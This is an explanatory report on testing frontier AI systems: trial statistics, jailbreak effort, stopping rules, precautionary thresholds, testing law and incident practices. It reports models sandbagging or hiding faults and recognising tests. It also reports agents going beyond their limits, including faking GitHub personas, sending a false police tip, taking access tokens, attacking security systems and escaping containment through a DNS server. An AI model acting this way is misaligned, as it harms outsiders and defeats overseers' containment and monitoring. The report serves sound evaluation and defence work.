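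The budget of 100,000 trials is also an assumption. Single prompts are cheap, and a developer that ran a million independent ones would move the boundary to about 1.4 in a million. Long agent tasks cost far more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attack, 100,000 attacks on AISI's Zero Energy range would cost about $17 million, so the practical limit on the number of trials in such tests is far lower than in Kaur's example.

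Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure about how often a system fails. For 520 trials, this happens when the worrying failure rate is above about 0.13 per cent. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure is fewer than expected and counts in the system's favour. The asymmetry between success and failure still holds for whether a system can fail at all, and Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure then provides evidence that no clean result can match. If a testing method wrongly reports a failure 1 per cent of the time, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 100, while a clean result hardly changes them.

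The formula also works for experts who adapt their attacks, as long as the evaluator counts each expert's whole campaign as one trial, since each message is based on the last reply. If ten experts send 500 messages each and none succeeds, the evaluator has ten trials without a success, not 5,000, and the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 26 per cent.

However, one failed campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of failed prompts. In Kaur's example, an expert would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of safe ones. If this expert fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a worrying rate of 0.1 per cent. Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the formula, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring the first requires a positive control, and developers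 who build such reference models almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Measuring the second requires a system that everyone agrees is safe. If the expert breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, a failed campaign provides no evidence about whether the customer's system is safe.

### Faults that a model could hide

A model that hid a fault perfectly during tests would have the same record as a model without the fault, however many trials the evaluator ran. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this undermines much of current AI regulation. They say that laws and guidelines increasingly rely on evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control, but that most evaluators can only observe its behaviour.

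The "audit gap" is their term for the difference between the access an evaluator would need and the access evaluators can get. They call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as those about bias or robustness to specified inputs.

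To measure the gap, they compiled an inventory of 21 entries. Seventeen are laws, standards or guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four, including a vetoed Californian bill, are there for comparison. They rated each entry green, amber or red according to whether an independent evaluator could verify the claims behind it. None was entirely green. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, came closest because it mostly limits its claims to what a behavioural test can check.

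The inventory is weaker evidence than it looks. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four entries against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their ratings also aren't fully consistent. They rated Article 55 of the EU's AI Act amber and California's SB 53 red, although both rely on behavioural tests and documents. They rated SB 53 red because they believe verifying its claims about catastrophic risk requires deeper access. But as they describe it, the law requires developers to report how they assessed such risks, which is easier than proving that a model has no hidden objectives. They acknowledge that many rules deliberately ask for a documented process instead of a proven outcome. The inventory is therefore better evidence that evaluators couldn't verify the strongest claims than that governments demand those claims.

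Their central argument is strongest for a model that hides its faults perfectly, which today's models don't do. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests raised its blackmail rate only modestly, which suggests that it was hiding its faults only partly, if at all. Behavioural tests therefore provide some evidence about hidden faults, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing how well the model hides them.

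The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for sandbagging by running an automated monitor on more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the monitor found no case of a model writing that it intended to underperform. The 3/*n* rule would put an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the rate of sandbagging, but only of the kind that a model writes about and the monitor picks up. AISI warns that models may have underperformed in ways its monitors couldn't detect.

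Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. One method is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept from the model's internal activity. They cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. AISI had less success with its probes, which detected sandbagging well in small models but became less accurate when a larger model worked on a more complex task with tools.

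A probe that finds nothing is also a negative result, since the model may represent deception in a way the probe never learned. To address this, Seth and Sankarapu propose combining probes with two other internal methods, having an independent evaluator repeat all three, and publishing the outcome even if the evaluator can't reproduce the original findings. They would reconsider their position if evaluators began to catch hidden objectives routinely from behaviour alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead suggests a scale of assurance levels in which higher levels require deeper access. The scale wouldn't remove the uncertainty, but it would let readers see how much remained.

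### Reporting the attacker's effort

Pass-or-fail results are especially uninformative for safeguards, because AISI has broken every system it has tested. The time an attack takes can still distinguish a weak system from a strong one. In one AISI comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert could use a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. Both attacks worked about equally well, so success rates alone would not have shown the roughly fortyfold difference in time.

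Such a figure applies only to the kind of request tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 AISI presentation by Davies, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single time for a whole product could therefore reassure a customer about a danger that the figure doesn't cover. AISI also cautions that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

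In 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The earlier 7-hour result concerned biology, so the difference doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to a version that customers may never have used.

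The account of GPT-5.6's testing is less precise. Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Developers also publish scores on fixed sets of attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and carried out new rounds of automated attacks. The score is good evidence of improvement against the attacks in the set, but it doesn't show how many hours an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

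The number of expert hours needed to break a system is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the expert's skill and on luck. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a single success after 7 hours is consistent with an average time to success of anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 200. Automation can also make the figure obsolete. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Evaluators should therefore report computing costs as well as hours, and say whether the testers started with an attack that had worked on an earlier model.

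Testers can report an unsuccessful search in the same way. If the chance of success per hour is again assumed to be constant, then after *T* hours without success the average time to success could still be as short as *T*/3, at 95 per cent confidence. The report should also name the version tested and describe the attacker. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposed questions for this purpose, covering the threat model, the testers' backgrounds and tools, and whether anyone else could reproduce the exercise. Developers often omit even simpler facts. Kaur reviewed nine documents about leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

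The wholesaler's evaluator could write that two testers who knew a real supplier's invoice layout spent a total of 30 hours attacking the January version, with all its filters on, and got no forgery into the payment queue. Fraudsters like these testers might still succeed after an average of ten hours. Because the agent will prepare payments of more than £5,000, the finance director could reasonably conclude that ten hours' work would still be worth a fraudster's time.

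## When should testers stop raising the difficulty?

The finance director could pay for another 30 hours of attacks, and then for more skilled attackers. Somebody can always think of a harder test, so the wholesaler and its evaluator need to agree on when to stop. They can stop when no plausible result would change the decision, when they have covered the agreed threat model, when the next test risks more harm than its information is worth, or when they have spent the budget.

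### Four grounds for stopping

A further test helps the customer only if at least one plausible result would lead to a different decision. OpenAI's biology tests are a borderline case. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a High level, at which a model needs strong protections before release, and a Critical level, at which it also needs them during development. OpenAI treats its recent models as High in biology. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company did the same with a new programming model and still tested it on four sets of questions about laboratory work. A low score would probably not have led OpenAI to remove the protections, so the tests were of little use for that decision. But they took little effort, and a sudden jump in the scores could have been a warning that the model was approaching Critical.

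The threat model also limits how far testers should raise the difficulty. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, a government wants to know whether an AI system would let software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. It is concerned only with attacks within the next year by people who work at these sites in its own country. The evaluator can then leave out tests of spying on a target from outside, because an insider already knows the site, and can ignore nuclear plants if the country has none. Once the evaluator has tested the remaining steps at the agreed level of skill, a harder test belongs to a different threat model. Full coverage can still miss attacks that the scope excludes, though. The wholesaler's first scope sheet rules out contact with staff, so an evaluator could cover it completely without learning what happens when a fraudster phones a clerk.

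A test can also be too dangerous to run even though its result would be useful. As models improve, the possible harm and the value of the information change, so the parties have to compare them again before each escalation. AISI did this too late for internet access. The parties may only need to postpone the test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company was pausing internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. If the parties abandon a test for good, their report should list the question as unanswered.

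Running out of money or time also leaves the question unanswered. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and run code by itself. Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours attacking it, and seven other experts each spent three to five hours trying dangerous biological tasks, while a group planning an attack could spend months. During SecureBio's tests, the agent also began to answer some questions after a single short step, without its usual long searches, and it scored lower on them than an older model, o3. With more time, SecureBio might have been able to repeat those questions.

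When testing stops because the budget has run out, the evaluator must report that as a limit on the test. Otherwise, a customer could buy a pass by paying for less testing. The evaluator should list what the testers had planned but not tried, and state whether they were still making progress when they stopped. If no trial produced a failure, the evaluator can add the 3/*n* bound for the kind of failure they looked for. OpenAI disclosed a limit on its testing in February 2026, when it reported that technical problems had prevented it from running 6 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications.

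### What is the next test worth?

Suppose that putting safeguards on a model causes a loss of 1 unit, in money and usefulness, and that releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 10. Safeguards are then worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10 per cent. Suppose also that the next test detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones.

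Experts first put the chance of danger at 60 per cent. Out of 100 such models, the test would miss 12 of the 60 dangerous ones and clear 36 of the 40 safe ones. Of the 48 models with a clean result, 12 would be dangerous, which is a 25 per cent chance. The developer should apply safeguards whatever the test finds, so the test is pointless.

If each model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, then out of 100 models the test would miss 4 of the 20 dangerous ones and clear 72 of the 80 safe ones. A cleared model would have about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous (4 out of 76), low enough to release it without safeguards. Without the test, the developer would put safeguards on all 100 models, at a cost of 100 units. With the test, the developer would spend 24 units on safeguards for the 24 flagged models and lose 40 units on the 4 missed ones, 64 in all. The test saves 0.36 units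 per model, before counting its own cost and risk.

| Chance of danger before the test | After a clean result | After an alarm | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 92% | Safeguards | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 67% | Safeguards | 0.36 |
| 10% | 2% | 47% | Either | 0.63 |
| 5% | 1% | 30% | No safeguards | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% | No safeguards | 0 |

The test has some value when the initial chance is between about 1.4 and 33 per cent. It is most valuable at 10 per cent, where the developer has no reason to prefer either choice. At 1 per cent, an alarm would probably be false and wouldn't justify the safeguards.

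The test's own risk can outweigh its value. If the test had a 4 per cent chance of causing an accident as harmful as releasing a dangerous model, the expected harm would be 0.4 units, more than the 0.36 the test saves at an initial chance of 20 per cent. Adding up the harms in this way also hides the fact that outsiders may suffer the accident while the developer gets the information.

When the chance of danger is 60 per cent, a more sensitive test could still change the decision, but only if it detected more than 93 per cent of dangerous models. Two tests of the original quality could also change it. If their errors were independent, two clean results would reduce the chance of danger from 60 to about 7 per cent. The parties should therefore ask whether the whole remaining plan could change the decision, as well as whether the next test could. Here the two-test plan would be worth only about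 0.11 units before costs, and less if both tests tended to miss the same dangers.

In practice, safeguards sometimes fail, and a test that can't change whether the developer applies them may still show which ones it needs. The initial probability is also a matter of judgement, so a developer that wanted to avoid a test could claim a probability of 60 per cent, or of 1 per cent. Recording the estimate and who made it at least lets others challenge it.

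### Safeguards without proof

When the chance of danger is 60 per cent, the developer in the example does best to pay for safeguards and skip the test. Real developers have done something similar through precautionary classification, in which they apply the protections for a danger level without having shown that the model reached it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which make it harder to steal the model or to get its help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but its policy required them for any model that it hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below the capability threshold. Anthropic said that it might remove them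 if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. It failed hard virology questions that o3 also usually failed. The experts found that its errors could still set back a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together take a model past it. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reasons in August 2025.

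In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a high risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI tested the model on difficult capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench and its own cyber range, and set what it calls a canary threshold for each. A model has to pass all three to count as High, but passing them doesn't prove that it is High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

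On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure how consistently a model succeeds, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor 87. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts and could easily be chance. OpenAI says the predecessor was not consistent enough for the High level, and other results may have separated the two models more clearly. But when scores are this close to a threshold, it is more sensible to apply the protections than to argue over a few attempts.

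OpenAI used the same approach one level up in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it said it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra. It would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Testing continued under the stricter controls. Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The extra tests were worth running even with precautions already in place,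 because different results could have allowed OpenAI to relax the controls.

### Does precaution overstate danger or excuse weak testing?

In *Risky Business*, NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers. An OpenAI researcher wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

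One objection is that the public will mistake the precaution for a finding of danger. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) leaves out the uncertainty, although the article's text is more careful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar mistake when he wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity. The same day, his company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations may erode people's trust, so that they pay less attention when a real danger appears. Precautions also burden users directly, since OpenAI expects Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to security.

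Another objection is that precaution rewards poor tests. The less a developer knows about its model, the more easily it can say that it cannot rule out a danger. GPT-5.3-Codex is the critics' best example, because the definition of High refers to hardened targets but OpenAI's cyber range had no active defences that could disrupt an attack. A hardened range would have addressed the question more directly, but AISI later needed five months to build one, and the protections were useful in the meantime. The objection is weaker for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI gave to three groups of outside experts, and for Astra, which OpenAI kept testing.

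Treating a model as High as a precaution also settles only that one boundary. The developer still has to show that the model isn't Critical, which takes a test good enough to rule that out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 likewise required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model under ASL-3 didn't need further safeguards.

A precautionary rating can also make it unclear what a company has promised. One reader commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asks how reaching ASL-3 differs from being treated as if a model had reached it, and whether the provisional wording means that Anthropic technically kept an earlier commitment. A developer can avoid this dispute by stating that every duty attached to a level also applies to a provisional rating. The protections also need checking. *ChatGPT Agent*,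 an essay on OpenAI's evaluations and safeguards, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place, and adds that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had. A precautionary rating therefore shifts much of the testing from the model's capability to its safeguards.

### What thresholds and safety cases ask for

Capability thresholds help testers decide what evidence they need, but some help much more than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its members' thresholds for hacking. One of Meta's is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice, for example with every system fully patched. An evaluator could build such a network and stop once the model had taken it over in repeated runs. Google DeepMind's threshold is "sufficient uplift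 with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". No cyber range measures expected harm, so testers could make their ranges harder for years without settling whether a model had crossed this threshold.

Gekker and colleagues say that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat model, and let experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. The threshold also determines how hard the tasks should be. Evaluators need tasks at the dangerous level and within some margin of it, so that they can see when a model is getting close. If a model reliably solves tasks at the dangerous level, harder ones don't help evaluators decide whether it has crossed the threshold, though they may be useful for the next one.

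OpenAI's canary thresholds let testers stop even earlier, because one failed test is enough to keep a model below High, subject to a review of other evidence. This saves work but relies on good elicitation, since a model given poor tools might miss a threshold it could reach with better ones.

Even with a clear threshold, testers must still decide how much evidence is enough. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open question, along with what "significantly" means in phrases such as "significantly enable". Anthropic built its 2023 policy on if-then commitments, which required stronger safeguards if a model exceeded certain capabilities. But models sometimes seemed to approach a threshold without clearly crossing it, which was one reason the company adopted a new policy in February 2026.

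A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to create unacceptable risk. The developer divides this claim into narrower ones, each about a type of attacker, an attack and a target. One such claim covers a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then picks tasks that stand in for the real attack, and has to show that a non-expert using the model still does worse on them than a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level up.

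The developer also has to show that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the list of attacks is complete. In the template, each claim comes with "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support it. Testers can use these to see where more work would help. If a model has failed a set of tasks but nobody has shown that the tasks resemble real attacks, a harder set of the same kind adds little. It would help more to ask experienced security specialists to compare the tasks with real attacks. Testing can stop when every narrow claim has the agreed evidence and someone has answered the defeaters.

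Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest harmful attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This can end testing early for a weak model, but some spot checks on harder tasks would be wise because AI systems' skills are uneven. No test before release can cover kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the argument. These measures help less with a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

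The template doesn't suit a model like Astra, which clearly can hack. Its developer has to argue that the safeguards hold or that the model behaves well, and harder capability tests support neither claim. In September OpenAI described a simulation, based on the Hugging Face incident, that tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But later that month AISI found in its simulations that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios differed, so both results can be right, but OpenAI's result alone would have been too little evidence for a broad claim about Astra's behaviour.

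### Who may call a halt?

Anyone who sees a test causing harm should be able to trigger an emergency shutdown, but ending a series of tests is a separate decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends protections, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. So the leaders who decide whether the evidence is sufficient are also responsible for the company's commercial success. An outside evaluator usually can't overrule them, but it can refuse to describe unfinished work as complete.

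A sensible rule would let the customer end the work when it no longer wants to pay, and let either the customer or the evaluator end it because of danger to outsiders. Only the evaluator would decide whether the report may say that the tests covered the threat model. The report would give the ground for stopping and name the person who invoked it. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, the leaders who ordered testers to stop attacking the weather software may have been entitled to do so, but under this rule, readers of the report would have learned that the testers had an open route into the system when they stopped.

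### Writing the rule before the results

People who choose when to stop after seeing the results can get the answer they want from an unchanged system. Suppose an agent fails 2 per cent of the time. A batch of 50 independent trials has a 36 per cent chance of containing no failures. If the customer orders a new batch after each failed one and stops at the first clean one, the chance of getting a clean batch within three attempts is 74 per cent. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers who make a small change between batches may believe that the last change fixed the fault. Testers should therefore set the number of batches in writing beforehand and report every batch.

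Thresholds should also be agreed before testing begins. Gekker and colleagues point out that a dispute about thresholds does much less damage during the design phase than during the final assessment. Once people have seen a score of 87 per cent, they know who would benefit from setting the threshold at 85 or at 90.

A fixed stopping rule can turn out to be wrong, for example if a new model is far more capable than anyone expected. The parties should be able to change it, but they should record the date, the reason and which results they had already seen. It should be easy to stop early because of danger, but stopping early because the results look good should require the evaluator's written agreement.

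The wholesaler's threat model might list four ways to forge an invoice, and testing would end after 50 attempts at each, using at least five designs. It would end sooner if 20 forgeries reached the payment queue, because the finance director has already decided that 20 are enough to reject the agent. The report would then also give the number of attempts, since stopping at a set number of failures slightly overstates the failure rate on average. If the two weeks ran out first, the evaluator would list the kinds of forgery nobody had tried, and the finance director would have to decide whether to pay for more testing or keep the agent away from payments above £5,000.

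## What limits protect people outside the test?

The wholesaler can only authorise attacks on systems it controls. Its scope sheet excludes the bank and all real suppliers, but the evaluator would have had no right to attack them anyway. The wholesaler may not fully control its own systems either. If a cloud company hosts its email, that company's rules on security testing also apply.

### Whose permission counts?

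Under computer-misuse law, whether access is an offence depends on this kind of permission. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data when the person knows that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised unless the person has the right to control that access or has consent from someone who does. The wholesaler's signature therefore protects the evaluator only on machines for which the wholesaler can give that consent.

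The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. It also lets some victims sue, for example if they lose at least $5,000 within a year. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy applies only to work designed to avoid harming anyone, and it doesn't prevent civil claims.

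Legislators wrote both laws with human intruders in mind, and it is unsettled how courts would treat an agent that picks its own target. An agent can't commit an offence itself, so a court would presumably ask what the people running it knew and intended. An evaluator who honestly believed the network was closed probably lacked the knowledge that section 1 requires. An evaluator who saw an agent attacking a stranger and let the run continue would find it much harder to argue this. Carelessness can lead to a civil claim even if nobody committed a crime.

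Outside platforms add their own conditions. GitHub, a site where many programmers share code, has long required a human to accept its terms for each account, including automated ones. After UK AISI's agents created several fake personas there, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms, according to AISI. Breaking a website's terms is usually a contract matter rather than a crime. Even if GitHub had allowed the automated accounts, it couldn't have consented to deception on behalf of the people deceived. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

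An agent can also harm outsiders without breaking in anywhere. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It used a form open to anyone. Its instructions prohibited logging in anywhere or sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. In another of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 took access tokens that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers, and used them to get public data that normally costs money. Lawyers could disagree about whether the government had authorised that, but an evaluator shouldn't leave the question to the agent.

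### The American agencies' ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation on 16 October. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies state that the practices are not legal guidance.

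A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, where those exist to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system, according to the National Law Review. The operator's policies can be implicit. AISI hadn't told its agents not to manipulate people, but their attempts at manipulation would still count. The definition also covers unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and misuse of physical equipment. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

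The definition covers only uninstructed actions, so it leaves out a break-in by an agent obeying an attacker's hidden instruction. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, calls this a blind spot. The distinction doesn't help the victim, but it does help investigators, because a hijacked agent needs a different remedy from one that went too far by itself. The break-in would still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

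Preparation starts with least privilege, which means giving an agent only the information, systems and tools its task requires. The agencies recommend infrastructure that the operator uses once and discards. They also recommend blocking all network destinations except those on a strict allowlist, and routing all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. The wholesaler's scope sheet already follows least privilege, since its agent can use only email and the payment tool inside the copy.

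Operators should have people and AI systems attack these containment controls before relying on them. The agencies add that AI systems should do this only where their out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems". These attacks are also adversarial tests, so they need limits for the same reasons.

Senior leaders should also judge the risk acceptable before any run starts or resumes. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which is practical, but an environment can become unsafe between them. After the summer's incidents, Irregular concluded that evaluators should recheck an environment before every run, because someone may have registered a web address that matches a fictional company's name since the last run.

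Operators should define each agent's permitted actions and then monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. They can also plant canaries, decoys that no agent should touch, so any contact with one shows that an agent has gone beyond its permitted actions. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. Operators should also test the monitors by attacking them, since a model's output may contain an exploit aimed at the software that reads it.

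When something goes wrong, the agencies want operators to preserve evidence and stop the activity. The evidence includes the model's weights, the test environment, logs with reliable timestamps, and actions the controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family than the one under investigation. Affected runs should shut down automatically while similar agents pause. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a reason to automate the shutdown.

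Switching off one machine may not be enough, because an agent may hold login details for several connected services. The workshop's report names withdrawing those details as an area needing more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Operators also have to remove anything that would let the activity restart, such as hidden code or a secret channel between agents. In AISI's case, for example, later agents found and used the accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

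Before restarting, operators should rebuild from verified copies and check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work. The agencies suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. This is a good check because the operator already knows what the controls should find, though it proves little about other kinds of incident. If the incident happened during training, operators must also make the repair without teaching the model to hide the behaviour.

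The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, to the government and to the public. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it used those systems only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' security teams. They should meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily explain to NIST and the NSA why the agent acted as it did.

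Outsiders affected by recent incidents have been told much later than they would like. Parnes notes that the false police tip went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a system there. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable". A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If such a deadline runs from discovery, it would have done little for the police, because Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September.

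Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal weight. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. The prediction is plausible. An evaluator who ignored the allowlist and then harmed a stranger would find it harder to claim that no one could have known to take more care.

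### What evaluators and developers changed

In its account of its July incident, AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges. It is now adding them there, and internet access for any test must be "actively justified" rather than granted by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

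Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It did not give up internet access altogether. It promised a white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access during pre-release tests, and said it would follow those practices itself.

On 9 October, Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access to all internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. New tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web use stopped every case Anthropic had reported, but future cases may look different.

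Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused any research run in which its newest models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately. By late August it was separating higher-risk work from the internet and reducing standing privileges, which are access rights that stay in force when nobody needs them, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Despite these measures, on 20 September a model found a way out through a misconfigured DNS server, part of the system that translates web addresses into numbers. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until 1 October.

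In the meantime, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI admits that these documents are not yet as rigorous as safety cases in other industries. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had strengthened containment for training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

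OpenAI's agents now practise on what the company calls an "offline world", a large store of saved web pages where they can browse and use applications without touching a live site. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's view that live access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". That wording does not rule out tests that Irregular says need the internet.

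### Live internet or isolation?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers rely on the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. Such a test could understate what criminals would do with the released model. The argument is sound for some tests. An attacker may look up a weakness published yesterday, rent a server or exploit the way a real service responds to odd requests, none of which is possible with a store of saved pages.

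Irregular's test about the malicious employee is a weaker example, because the company and its database were fictional. A live connection might have made the early research phase more realistic, but the model didn't need it to reach the database. AISI's Zero Energy range, which ran without internet access, clearly separated strong models from weak ones. An evaluator who wants live access should therefore be able to name the step that would fail without it.

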